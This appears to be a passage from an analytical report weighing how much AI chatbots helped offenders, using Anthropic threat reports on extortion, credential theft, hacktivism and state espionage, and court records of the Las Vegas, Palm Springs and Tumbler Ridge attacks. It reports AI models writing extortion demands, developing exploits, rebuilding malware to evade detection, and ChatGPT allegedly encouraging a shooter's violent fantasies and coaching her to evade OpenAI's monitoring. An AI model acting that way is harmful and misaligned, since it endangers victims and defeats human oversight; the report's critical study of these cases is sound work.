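Claude clearly took part in most of the crime, but it is less clear whether Claude made the crime feasible. Anthropic writes that such attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for individuals to carry out manually, which implies that some individuals could do it. It later makes the stronger claim that one operator can now have the impact of an entire criminal team. Both statements are inferences about what people could do without Claude, and Anthropic gives no history of the offender to support them.

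The instruction file is the best clue to the offender's skill. It listed techniques, the locations of tools and a seven-step checklist for each new network. A beginner would struggle to write such a file but could have copied it or had a model draft it, and Anthropic doesn't explain where it came from. The company also says that the file was only a guide and that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions. So the offender may have been a competent intruder whom Claude made faster, or a weak one who could not have got past the second row of the table without it.

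The case that AI increased the scale of the crime is stronger, and it rests more on the work after the theft than on the scanning. The number of systems scanned is impressive, but ordinary programs have long done that job, and the offender's own file listed some. After the theft, someone has to read each victim's records, work out what would embarrass or endanger that organization, and write a demand to match. Conventional software does this badly, and each additional victim adds hours of work. The logs show that Claude did this for one organization after another, but the number of hours it saved is a guess.

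The offender demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in the ransom notes, though Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that demands occasionally exceeded that range. If all 17 organizations received a demand within the range, the total was between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million. The offender could have received any part of that, or nothing. Claude also produced "profit plans" that estimated the chance of success, but these estimates were a model's guesses, and no victim's response confirms them. Outsiders can't judge how persuasive the notes were, because Anthropic labels the examples it prints as simulated.

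### Credential thieves and a lone hacktivist

One case in the September 2026 report involves an established criminal business, and another involves a single person with a political motive. Anthropic gives each group it tracks a number with the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group. It suspects that the operators it calls GTG-50014 are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data on a large scale and demanding payment not to leak it. GTG-50029 is a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026.

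| Step | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | The hacktivist |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Operators ran automated searches for leaked credentials | Hacktivist built a scanner to find exposed API keys |
| Choosing targets | Operators mostly followed the credentials they found | Hacktivist chose targets for their politics |
| Getting in | Operators used stolen credentials and deceived employees | Hacktivist and Claude developed a way to exploit an undocumented flaw |
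| Searching systems and taking data | AI agents did much of it, and in one breach nearly all | AI agents did much of it under the hacktivist's direction |
| Using the data | Operators sold it or threatened to leak it | Hacktivist built a search service with AI help and published it |
| Money | Operators made ransom demands, with no payment reported | No demand reported |

AI did not make data theft and extortion feasible for ShinyHunters as a collective. Anthropic says that opportunistic criminals were already searching the internet for ways in, and selling what they stole, before AI. AI might have made a difference to individual affiliates. Anthropic notes that operators very often "may not directly understand each target environment" and leave the details to the AI, but delegating a task is weak evidence of being unable to do it.

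Not all of the affiliates' large numbers are evidence that AI increased the scale of their crimes. One operator's machines downloaded 1.8 million mobile apps and used an existing program to search them for credentials that developers had left in the code. This is ordinary automation. It counts as AI's contribution only if Claude wrote software that the operator couldn't have written, bought or borrowed, and Anthropic doesn't show that. Another affiliate took data belonging to roughly 200 organizations by breaking into one software company that served them all. An intruder who did everything by hand would have found the same customers' data there.

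The timings are more informative. After that breach, the affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, operators went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The logs are good evidence for these durations, but Anthropic does not report how long the same people took before they had Claude, which a comparison would require. Anthropic plausibly attributes the speed to AI's ability to make sense of an unfamiliar and oddly configured system much faster than a person reading through it. AI therefore probably increased the scale of these operations, but by an unknown factor.

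The case doesn't provide enough information to estimate the attacker's success. Anthropic describes breaches but gives no count of failed attempts. The only income it mentions is $2,000 and $5,000 that the attacker boasted of collecting from two of the victims through bug-bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws.

The case that AI made the crime feasible is stronger for the hacktivist, because one person rarely has all the skills the work required. In a single session, Claude helped to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist also merged stolen records with older leaked data, tens of millions of rows altogether, to create a dark web service where people affiliated with a political movement could be looked up by name.

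Anthropic concludes that AI is turning low-level hacktivists into "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for patient and well-resourced intruders. Its logs show the hacktivist developing the exploit with Claude's help. The logs would be close to what Collier calls a smoking gun if they also showed the hacktivist failing at the same task before getting that help, but Anthropic reports no such failures.

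However, the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, and the hacktivist had built a custom scanner to find such keys. If the scanner came first, the hacktivist built it without the stolen access, which suggests either programming skill or another source of AI help. A capable programmer could probably have attacked a few sites through known flaws and posted the results without AI. So AI may well have made it feasible for one person to run the campaign in this form, while a smaller and cruder one was possible anyway. Confidence in this judgment should be low because it rests on so little information about the person.

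The logs show that one individual pursued 42 targets and gained internal access to at least 14, or one in three. This is the only success rate in any of the three cases, and there is no unaided rate to compare it with. If the hacktivist would have got into one target in 30 without AI, AI multiplied the chance of success by ten, but if the unaided rate was also one in three, AI made no difference to it. The outcome is better documented than in the extortion cases, though. A hacktivist's script can also end with publication, which removes the payment and laundering steps, where AI helps least.

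### Intruders who already had the skill

Intruders who work for governments are a useful comparison because few people doubt that they could break into networks before they used AI. Anthropic connects the group GTG-20006 with Russian state espionage and says its attribution agrees with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its operators built AI workflows that checked whether security products detected their malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected.

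Espionage groups have always replaced their tools after defenders learned to spot them. Here, AI reduced the effort of each replacement but didn't make replacement newly possible. It may also have increased the operators' success, since they could keep trying in private until something worked. Anthropic says that capable attackers can now get around detections faster than defenders write them, "at least in theory". That qualification is fair, because the company doesn't report how long a rebuild took with or without AI.

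Claude had more freedom in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Claude mapped the victims' systems, exploited a flaw, collected credentials and decided what to probe next, while the human operators set the strategy and directed the final removal of data. The operators had also built the software that connected Claude to existing security-testing tools and let it act on its own, so much of their skill went into the preparation scene, before the AI did anything. Later offenders may need less of that skill, since Anthropic reports that publicly available tools now reproduce much of this software.

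GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, used Claude to search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes this as the work of Chinese undergraduates. Two of the operators were students, but according to Anthropic, one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. That student's baseline is much higher than the word "undergraduate" suggests.

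### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic defines uplift as the boost in capability from AI, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". These are different quantities, because a hacker can gain a great deal of capability and do no harm with it, for example if police arrest them first. Anthropic says it tries to determine how AI affected the speed, scale and depth of a given actor's work. It doesn't define these three terms or give a scale for measuring them.

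Speed is the easiest to document because every log has timestamps. It matters to the victims only when it increases scale or success. An offender who finishes a theft in three hours instead of three days can use the time saved to commit more thefts, or can finish before anyone notices. He gains little if he spends that time waiting for a company to answer his ransom note.

Anthropic uses "scale" in roughly the same sense as this report. "Depth" seems to mean how far an operation reaches into a victim's systems, and sometimes the depth of knowledge available to the attacker. In the formula for expected harm, the first meaning would mostly affect the loss from each successful attack. The list doesn't include success or feasibility as separate items, even though Anthropic's boldest heading, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", is about feasibility.

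The case of GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group or individual, shows why success should be assessed separately from speed and scale. In about four days, a campaign from its infrastructure attacked roughly 30 AI companies with similar techniques. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen approaches all failed.

The text of the intrusion section gives no measured baseline for any of its cases, only verbal comparisons. Anthropic says that the campaigns of the hacktivist, the criminals and the Russian operator would have needed many skilled people "even just a year ago", and that they processed stolen data in volumes "no individual human operator could manage manually". Manual work is too low a baseline, because criminals already had scripts and commercial software for sorting stolen databases before Claude existed.

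Comparing with a year ago has a different flaw. Attackers' other tools also changed during that year, and AI was already in use at the start of it. A year before the report's publication was September 2025, a month after Anthropic had described one person using Claude to extort at least a dozen organizations. The comparison is therefore partly between newer and older AI, when the question is how crimes with AI differ from crimes without it.

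The report's section on surveillance comes closest to a before-and-after record. According to Anthropic, a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. This compares the unit with its own past, but without its old staff numbers and output, we can't tell whether AI multiplied the investigations or only cut the wage bill.

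Anthropic distinguishes autonomy from harm, a caution that many summaries of AI crime lack, and notes that humans directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. It believes AI lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the possible payoff much the same, which makes less valuable targets worth attacking. This argument about scale agrees with what Cisco Talos expects of payment fraud.

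Some providers also conclude in their reports that an operation achieved little. In one biological case, Anthropic rates the help that Claude gave a researcher as limited and mostly clerical, partly because a stronger Claude model would have helped more. Anthropic is therefore comparing Claude's help with that of better AI as well as with no AI. Anthropic sorts influence campaigns with the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far content spreads beyond where it began. A French advertising agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but reached only the second category, with little visible engagement.

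OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached a similar verdict in its August 2026 report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*. It found that a campaign built around a supposed think tank appeared to have reached relatively small audiences. The report's format would suit intrusions well, though neither case involves one. It has separate headings for AI activity, non-AI activity and impact, which makes it harder to forget the steps that the offenders carried out by other means. A small impact doesn't prove that AI contributed little. The French agency's articles found few readers, but it could hardly have written so much in so many languages as cheaply without AI.

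### What 832 banned accounts add

Notable cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones, so a larger sample is useful. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 actions. The sample is not random because they kept only accounts with enough detail to classify.

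Most of these people used AI to prepare. About 560 accounts, or 67 percent, used it to develop malicious software, while only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it to move from one system to another inside a victim's network. This may be because offenders most need help with preparation, or because Claude is most willing to help with it. Many may never have reached a victim, and some may have used other tools for the later steps, which Anthropic couldn't see. A count of requests doesn't show whether offenders needed AI's help or just found it convenient.

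Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the threat the actor poses, 35 for the model's ability to enable the harm, and 30 for actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

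The score adds its parts together, whereas the formula for expected harm multiplies them. The researchers chose addition because working malicious software with no known victim would score zero under multiplication, and they want defenders to hear about it early. An account with 30 points for threat, 30 for the model's capacity and none for impact would score 60, well above the average of 46.8, though it had harmed nobody. This is sensible for an alarm, but it means that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed, as the researchers acknowledge, and that a rise in the average doesn't measure uplift.

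One of the researchers' main findings is that accounts that used AI to move through networks had the highest scores. They treat this use as the strongest marker of a dangerous actor. But they also say they gave such activities the most weight in the scoring, so the link is at least partly a product of the scoring rules.

Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company takes the small gap as a sign that AI now does the technical work for people who lack the knowledge. That may be right, but Claude graded the actors' skill from their prompts and their use of tools, so the grade reflects how they behaved while using AI. An expert who types lazy requests could look like a novice. The study also has no comparison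 group of offenders working without AI, so we can't tell whether the gap would be wider among them or just as small.

The researchers tested whether their results depended on the skill grade by removing it. The accounts stayed in nearly the same order of risk, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The ranking is therefore stable, but this test can't show what any of the 832 account holders would have managed without AI.

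The telecommunications company Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* bears more directly on the baseline. It includes an analysis made with Anthropic, and TechTarget reports that less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted actions in that analysis involved uncommon techniques. Common techniques tend to have manuals and ready-made tools, so an experienced intruder would often have had a decent substitute for Claude. A novice who couldn't follow the manual might not have been able to use the same techniques without help. The figure makes large gains in feasibility less likely for skilled offenders but doesn't settle the question for everyone else.

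### Disputes over the reports

Security practitioners have harshly criticized some of this work. After Anthropic announced the espionage campaign in November 2025, The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The complaint was that Anthropic had advertised what its AI could do for intruders without publishing any indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses that defenders can look for in their own systems. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent researchers disputed that the attack was as automated and unprecedented as Anthropic claimed.

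The research firm Forrester sided with the companies in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, which argues that such disclosures give security managers intelligence they can act on and continue the industry's older habit of sharing warnings. A description of how attackers use AI can help a company plan its defenses even if nobody outside the AI company can confirm the details, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the details are right.

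Anthropic's September 2026 report lists indicators for several of its intrusion cases, which answers part of the complaint. A company that finds one of the listed addresses in its records has some confirmation that the operation was real, but it can't confirm from the indicators that the intruder needed Claude. Readers still disagree about how much the cases show. CyberScoop took the report to mean that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarized the same cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". The evidence fits The Next Web's reading better, because it is fairly good on savings in time and labor, while claims about what the offenders lacked the skill to do rest mostly on inference.

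Anthropic could narrow that gap with records it already has, because what offenders do after a ban may show what alternatives they had. The report describes this for one of its biological cases, in which the operator of a banned platform for researchers regained access within days and later sent sensitive requests to other companies' models. It gives no such account for the extortionist, the ShinyHunters affiliates or the hacktivist.

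## Police and court records of violent attacks

After a violent attack, police can search the offender's home, trace purchases, read private notes and question friends. This gives them evidence that an AI company never sees about the steps the offender took away from the chatbot, and it sometimes shows what the offender could already do before using one. The public rarely sees all of this evidence because police, prosecutors, victims' lawyers and AI companies each release the parts that serve their own purposes. None of them is responsible for estimating what the offender would have done without AI.

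Three North American attacks show how much such records can establish. On January 1, 2025, a soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. On May 17, 2025, a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. All three attackers had used a chatbot beforehand, and all three died, so nobody can ask them how they would have managed without it.

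### Who selects the evidence

A seized phone or laptop is usually the best source for a baseline, because it may hold web searches, videos and notes as well as chats. If the offender saved a manual a month before asking a chatbot for the same information, the manual was an available alternative. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) promised a thorough review of electronic devices, social media and online activity, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). But police choose what to announce, and news outlets are more likely to report a few questions to a chatbot than the ordinary searches around them.

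The AI company holds the fullest copy of the chats and may not want to hand it over. British Columbia's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Mother Jones magazine published the first extracts in September 2026 without disclosing its sources (The Canadian Press, 2026, *'Horrifying'*). Readers of a leak don't know who chose the extracts or what that person left out.

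OpenAI then tried to keep the logs sealed in the lawsuits that victims, families and the province had brought against it. A federal judge in California mostly refused on December 3, 2026. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions requested by the plaintiffs. The redacted material includes conversations with "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making weapons. Withholding these conversations is sensible, but they bear most directly on feasibility. Outsiders will therefore be able to read more about the attacker's state of mind than about any practical help she received.

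In charging papers, a prosecutor has to give a judge reason to believe that a particular living person committed a particular offense, and includes AI use only if it helps to show that. When the attacker is dead, the papers concern someone else, such as a supplier, and may include only a sentence or two about the attacker's chats.

In a civil suit, the plaintiffs quote the most damaging passages they can find, and the company can later quote the chatbot's refusals and warnings. The company may first file a motion to dismiss, which generally asks the court to throw out the case even if everything the plaintiffs allege is true. OpenAI filed dozens of these motions in the Tumbler Ridge cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argued that any legal action belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court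 to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). A ruling on where the cases belong would not settle what ChatGPT contributed.

The table divides each attack into seven steps and shows how AI was used at each. "None described" means that the accounts discussed below mention no AI use at that step, though AI may still have been used.

| Step | Las Vegas | Palm Springs | Tumbler Ridge (plaintiffs' account) |
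|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | None described | None described | Engaged with violent fantasies and predicted fame |
| Target choice | None described | None described | None described |
| Acquisition | Answered questions about materials and the law on buying them | None described | Gave advice on firearms |
| Preparation | Gave information about explosives | Gave information about explosives | Helped to fix a homemade firearm part |
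| Avoiding notice | Unclear | None described | Coached her on avoiding OpenAI's monitoring |
| Attack | None described | None described | Answered a question about timing that day |
| Aftermath | None described | None described | Wrote imaginary coverage in advance |

### Las Vegas: an offender with military training

Matthew Livelsberger, the Las Vegas attacker, was a soldier in the US Army's special forces. He rented the truck, loaded it with materials the public can buy, parked at the hotel entrance and shot himself just before the explosion. Seven people had minor injuries. He left writings that presented the act as a wake-up call for the country. Nothing in the police account suggests that a chatbot gave him the idea or the target.

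Police announced within a week that the attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive materials, ammunition and the legality of fireworks. The Las Vegas sheriff called this use of AI a "game-changer". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity. These statements are compatible, because the sheriff was describing something new in a criminal investigation and OpenAI was claiming that the attacker could have found the same information without ChatGPT. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that claim, but it is plausible here because he asked about products on open sale.

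*Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a commentary by the Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist groups, argues that without AI, Livelsberger's research would have taken much longer and "raised some flags". It gives no timings to support the first claim. The second is also doubtful, because a web search about fireworks is unlikely to have alerted anyone.

Livelsberger's service as a Green Beret suggests a high baseline but doesn't establish one, because special forces teams divide their work among specialists in weapons, engineering, medicine, communications and intelligence. A communications specialist may know little about demolition. Soon after the attack, a federal explosives agent said the device was cruder than he would have expected from someone with such experience. Livelsberger may have lacked the relevant training, in which case ChatGPT may have filled a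 real gap, or he may have known how to build something better and chosen not to. An analyst would need his training file to choose between these explanations, because his rank and unit are consistent with both.

The choice matters less here because he had good alternatives either way. He could have used a search engine, or asked fellow soldiers without arousing much suspicion. It is also hard to find a bottleneck among the practical steps, since he could buy the materials in shops, rent the truck and drive up to the hotel entrance. His willingness to die was probably the rarest thing the attack required, and no published record connects ChatGPT with it.

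On this evidence, his use of AI was incidental. We can be highly confident that he used ChatGPT, since police found the questions, but only moderately confident that he could have carried out the attack without it. Any figure for the hours it saved him would be a guess.

### Palm Springs: a chatbot and a human supplier

The Palm Springs bomb killed the man who set it off, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. Bartkus chose a fertility clinic because he believed it is wrong to bring people into the world. Much of what the public knows about his preparations comes from a criminal complaint that federal prosecutors filed in June 2025 against another man, Daniel Park. They accused Park, who shared Bartkus's beliefs, of sending him large quantities of an ingredient for explosives. Park died in custody later that month, so the accusation never went to trial.

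According to the complaint, Bartkus used an AI chat application to research explosives in January 2025. Three days later, Park came to stay with him for about two weeks, and the two men experimented in Bartkus's garage. The attack followed in May.

This order of events passes what Collier calls a hoop test. Bartkus consulted the chatbot before the experiments, so it could have helped him. But if the chatbot had refused to answer, he could have learned the same things by experimenting or, three days later, by asking his partner Park, who was interested in explosives.

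AI also gave no reported help with acquiring materials, which looks more like the limiting step. Someone who learns about a material from a chatbot still has to obtain it. Without Park, Bartkus would have needed another supplier or had to buy everything himself and risk attracting attention.

A complaint against Park will naturally make him look indispensable, and its drafters had no reason to dwell on the chatbot, so this evidence calls for some caution. If the families of the injured had sued the AI company instead, their lawyers might have described the same three weeks with the chat records at the center. Comparing the chatbot's answers with what the two men did in the garage would help show how much AI contributed. If their first attempts followed those answers closely and departed from anything Park had brought with him, AI's part was larger than the complaint suggests. Until someone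 publishes such a comparison, the use of AI counts as incidental, with moderate confidence at best.

### Tumbler Ridge: practical help

Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She wounded 27 people before killing herself. On December 8, 2026, after the judge's ruling, the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that quotes her conversations with ChatGPT at length. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) summarizes the complaint. The account below is the plaintiffs' and draws on logs from more than a year of use.

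The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar advice on firearms and on causing more deaths. It also allegedly helped her fix a fault in a 3D-printed ammunition magazine, which she is believed to have used in the attack. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of school shootings, and ChatGPT answered.

The magazine is the best candidate for practical uplift, because the help was specific and the object apparently played a part in the crime. However, the order of the chats suggests that the uplift was limited. The Canadian Press, summarizing Mother Jones's November article, reports that ChatGPT first praised a device she had already made and only later advised her on improving it. She evidently had a printer and enough skill to produce the part. Hobbyists also discuss such faults online, so she might have found a solution elsewhere.

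The magazine also wasn't necessary for a shooting. In the formula for expected harm, a better magazine would mainly raise L, the loss from a successful attack, which could mean more deaths. An investigator might be able to estimate the effect from the number and order of the shots, but the complaint's summary contains no such analysis.

ChatGPT's answer about timing is shocking, but it gave her little new information, because a local teenager knows when a school is full. She also received it on the day of the attack, when her plans were far advanced, so it is weak evidence that ChatGPT changed anything she did.

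Van Rootselaar may also have had a human adviser. US prosecutors have charged a Washington state woman with conspiracy, alleging that she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave advice, and agreed to livestream the attack and not call the police. If the allegations are true, a realistic baseline for Van Rootselaar has to include this woman's help, just as the baseline for Bartkus includes Park's.

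### Tumbler Ridge: intent

The more serious allegation is that ChatGPT helped make Van Rootselaar want to carry out the attack, or keep wanting to. According to the complaint, it engaged with her fantasies of mass violence for more than a year, wrote a fake news story and an encyclopedia entry based on them, and told her that she would be "infamous" and "worshipped" if she killed a certain number of people. The judge noted that she had told ChatGPT she was a minor with mental health problems.

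A person has to keep intending a crime through weeks or months of preparation and can drop it at any point. A crime script captures this poorly because it treats intent as something the offender has from the start, or at most as a first step to complete before the others. Encouragement could matter at every step without showing up as help with any of them.

A hypothetical calculation shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose someone planning an attack has a 10 percent chance of giving up in any given month. Over eight months, the chance of persisting is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. If encouragement halves the monthly chance of giving up, the chance of persisting rises to 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. An analyst reading the log for one month would have to tell whether that person's chance of giving up was 10 percent or 5 percent, which no log can show.

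The logs also can't rule out that the chatbot made violence less likely. Some people write down violent fantasies and never act on them, and a chatbot may sometimes take the place of a worse audience. The complaint's extracts don't suggest that this happened here, but lawyers chose them to support the opposite conclusion.

Better evidence might come from outside the chats. If Van Rootselaar's diaries or posts described a plan before she first discussed violence with ChatGPT, then ChatGPT did not give her the idea. If her plans repeatedly became firmer soon after particular answers, the case for influence would be stronger. The full logs would also show how often ChatGPT discouraged her and what she did next. The alleged human accomplice complicates this, because encouragement from either the accomplice or ChatGPT might have been enough on its own. Under the but-for test, neither would then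 count as a cause, as with interchangeable chatbots.

So ChatGPT's effect on her intent is unknown. "Incidental" is the correct label for an effect the evidence can't show, but it would be a mistake to stop there. The Las Vegas case gets that label because the task was easy and good alternatives were available, while this case gets it because the method can't measure an effect on intent.

### Tumbler Ridge: detection

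In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI's automated review system flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations about gun violence, and staff debated whether to notify the police, according to Mother Jones (2026). Company leaders decided against it and banned the account. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that an OpenAI vice-president later said the violations did not show "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the RCMP had named her, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

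The plaintiffs allege that she told ChatGPT about the ban and that it coached her on avoiding another one. Most of the headlines feature this allegation, and it is a serious one about the product. It is an odd contribution to the crime, though, because the alleged coaching protected her from OpenAI's own monitoring, which she would not have faced if she had planned the attack in a notebook.

ChatGPT may therefore have made her easier to catch than she would have been without AI. It gave OpenAI, which had a threat-assessment team, a written record of her fantasies, and she had identified herself as a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. The plaintiffs say that this team urged the company to call the police. OpenAI did not pass the record on, so it did not help prevent the attack. The coaching mattered to the extent that it kept the conversations going, so its importance depends on how much the later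 conversations added, which is again a question about the magazine and intent.

Negligence law uses a different comparison. The plaintiffs need to show what would have happened if OpenAI had taken reasonable care, for example by alerting the RCMP in June 2025. If a visit from an officer might have prevented the shooting, OpenAI's silence could be a cause of the deaths even if ChatGPT's answers contributed nothing to them. The company could also be found not liable even if ChatGPT had changed the shooter's mind, so a verdict for either side would be poor evidence of whether ChatGPT provided uplift.

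OpenAI's public replies mostly concern its conduct. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April 2026 for the company not alerting police. The same month, the company said it had improved how it responds to distress, handles threats of violence and detects repeat violators. On the day of the new filing, a spokesman called the massacre an "unspeakable tragedy" and promised to keep working with governments and police. In a separate suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had read and debated the conversations.

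### A database of plots

Three cases are too few to show whether AI-assisted attacks are becoming more common, but a database kept by terrorism researchers Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber might show this. They introduced it in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025), which Militant Wire published and Small Wars Journal reprinted the opening of. The database covers plots and attacks in 2025 in which someone used AI for operational planning. It includes foiled plots but excludes cases where AI was used only for propaganda.

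Broekaert and Webber describe three ways plotters used AI. Plotters learned about subjects ranging from how to keep their plans secret to how explosives work. They visualized scenarios, for example by making images of the attack they planned. They also refined their tactics in conversation with AI, getting guidance fitted to their own situation. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, a news story that draws on the same analysis, mentions cases in the United States, Canada, Israel and Finland.

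The reprinted opening calls the rise in 2025 "notable" but gives no number of cases, so readers can't compare it with the number of plots overall or with the growth in chatbot use. The inclusion rule covers any case in which AI was used, however little that mattered, so Livelsberger's questions about the legality of fireworks would count as planning, as would a chatbot's complete design for an attack. The rule also leaves out plots without AI, which readers would need to tell whether the AI users got further, did more damage or got caught more often.

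A few months earlier, David Wells, a former head of research at the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate, had warned in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025) that AI would turn up in more terrorism investigations simply because more people, especially young people, were using chatbots in place of search engines. An increase could mean that attackers were innovating or that they were using chatbots as other people do.

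### Efficiency or new capability

Wells also looked at three incidents from 2025: the Las Vegas explosion, a school stabbing in Finland by a 16-year-old who used AI to prepare and to draft his manifesto, and the case of a man arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto New York subway tracks, who claimed that AI had helped him make it. He concluded that no publicly known case showed AI providing a capability that would have been difficult to get by other means. He added that at least two of the three incidents might not be terrorism.

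By 2026, terrorism researchers had developed this observation into a broader argument that AI has added more to attackers' efficiency than to their capabilities. In their view, attackers want tools that are cheap, reliable, easy to get and easy to adapt. The Provisional IRA built bombs around a pocket timer made to remind motorists about their parking meters, and many recent attackers have used knives and cars. Chatbots are cheap and easy to get, so attackers will use them. Chatbots speed up producing propaganda and researching targets, but attackers could already do both.

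There is little evidence for the more frightening predictions, such as novel weapons and chatbots that radicalize people in large numbers. Unusual weapons still require materials and practical skill, and people usually come to terrorism through relationships and circumstances that a machine can't easily reproduce. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Exaggerating the threat also diverts money and attention from preventing ordinary attacks.

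Las Vegas and Palm Springs fit this argument well. In both cases, AI supplied information the offender could have found elsewhere, and the attack depended on things AI didn't supply. The practical help alleged in Tumbler Ridge also fits, though there is some doubt about the magazine.

One weakness of the argument is that information "available elsewhere" may not be usable by a particular person. A frightened 18-year-old may be unable to follow a manual written for trained soldiers, but a chatbot that keeps answering follow-up questions could make it usable. None of the three cases shows this happening, but they are poor tests of what AI does for an isolated novice, because two of the attackers allegedly had human help and the third had been in the special forces. A government test of chatbots on attack planning addresses that question more directly.

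The other weak point is intent. A framework built around tools and capabilities doesn't help much in assessing a chatbot that talks with a lonely person about their fantasy of murder. The claim that radicalization is a social process may well be correct, but Van Rootselaar talked to ChatGPT for more than a year, and one open question is whether such a relationship counts as social.

Some analysts think the threat is much larger. The Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors extremist groups, spent three years collecting examples of jihadist interest in AI. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals* (2025) describes the resulting report, which covers attack planning as well as posters, music videos and audio. The examples show interest in AI but provide little evidence of its effects. One prominent example is the attack on Bourbon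 Street in New Orleans, in which a man killed 14 people on the same day as the Las Vegas explosion. The FBI said that he had filmed the area beforehand with smart glasses. Any small camera could have done that, so although the case involved AI-related technology, there is no evidence that the AI mattered.

The Counter Extremism Project makes a better case by arguing that efficiency is itself dangerous. Planning an attack used to be slow, which gave the planner time to reconsider and the police time to intervene. If AI shortens the preparation, it removes some of that protection even when all the information was already public. In the earlier invented example, where a planner has a 10 percent chance of giving up each month, cutting the preparation from eight months to two raises the chance of persisting from 43 percent to 81 percent.

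This argument is sound in principle, so "only efficiency" is not always reassuring. But the cases offer it little support. Bartkus attacked almost four months after his reported AI research. Van Rootselaar discussed violence with ChatGPT for more than a year, and OpenAI had eight months after the first ban to contact the police. Livelsberger's preparations may have been quick, but no one has shown that they would have been slow without AI. The Counter Extremism Project also says that chatbots let people gather information without raising flags, but in Tumbler Ridge the chatbot's operator raised one.

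All these cases also involved weaker models than today's. Livelsberger used ChatGPT in late 2024, and even the Tumbler Ridge conversations ended in February 2026. A finding that AI added little to one of these attacks is limited evidence about what a stronger model could add now, particularly at technical steps where older models made mistakes.

According to Wells, organized criminals took up AI faster than terrorists and with clearer results, above all in fraud. Part of the reason may be that saving time matters less to a man who expects to die in his only attack than to someone who commits the same crime every day.

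## Case records of AI-assisted fraud

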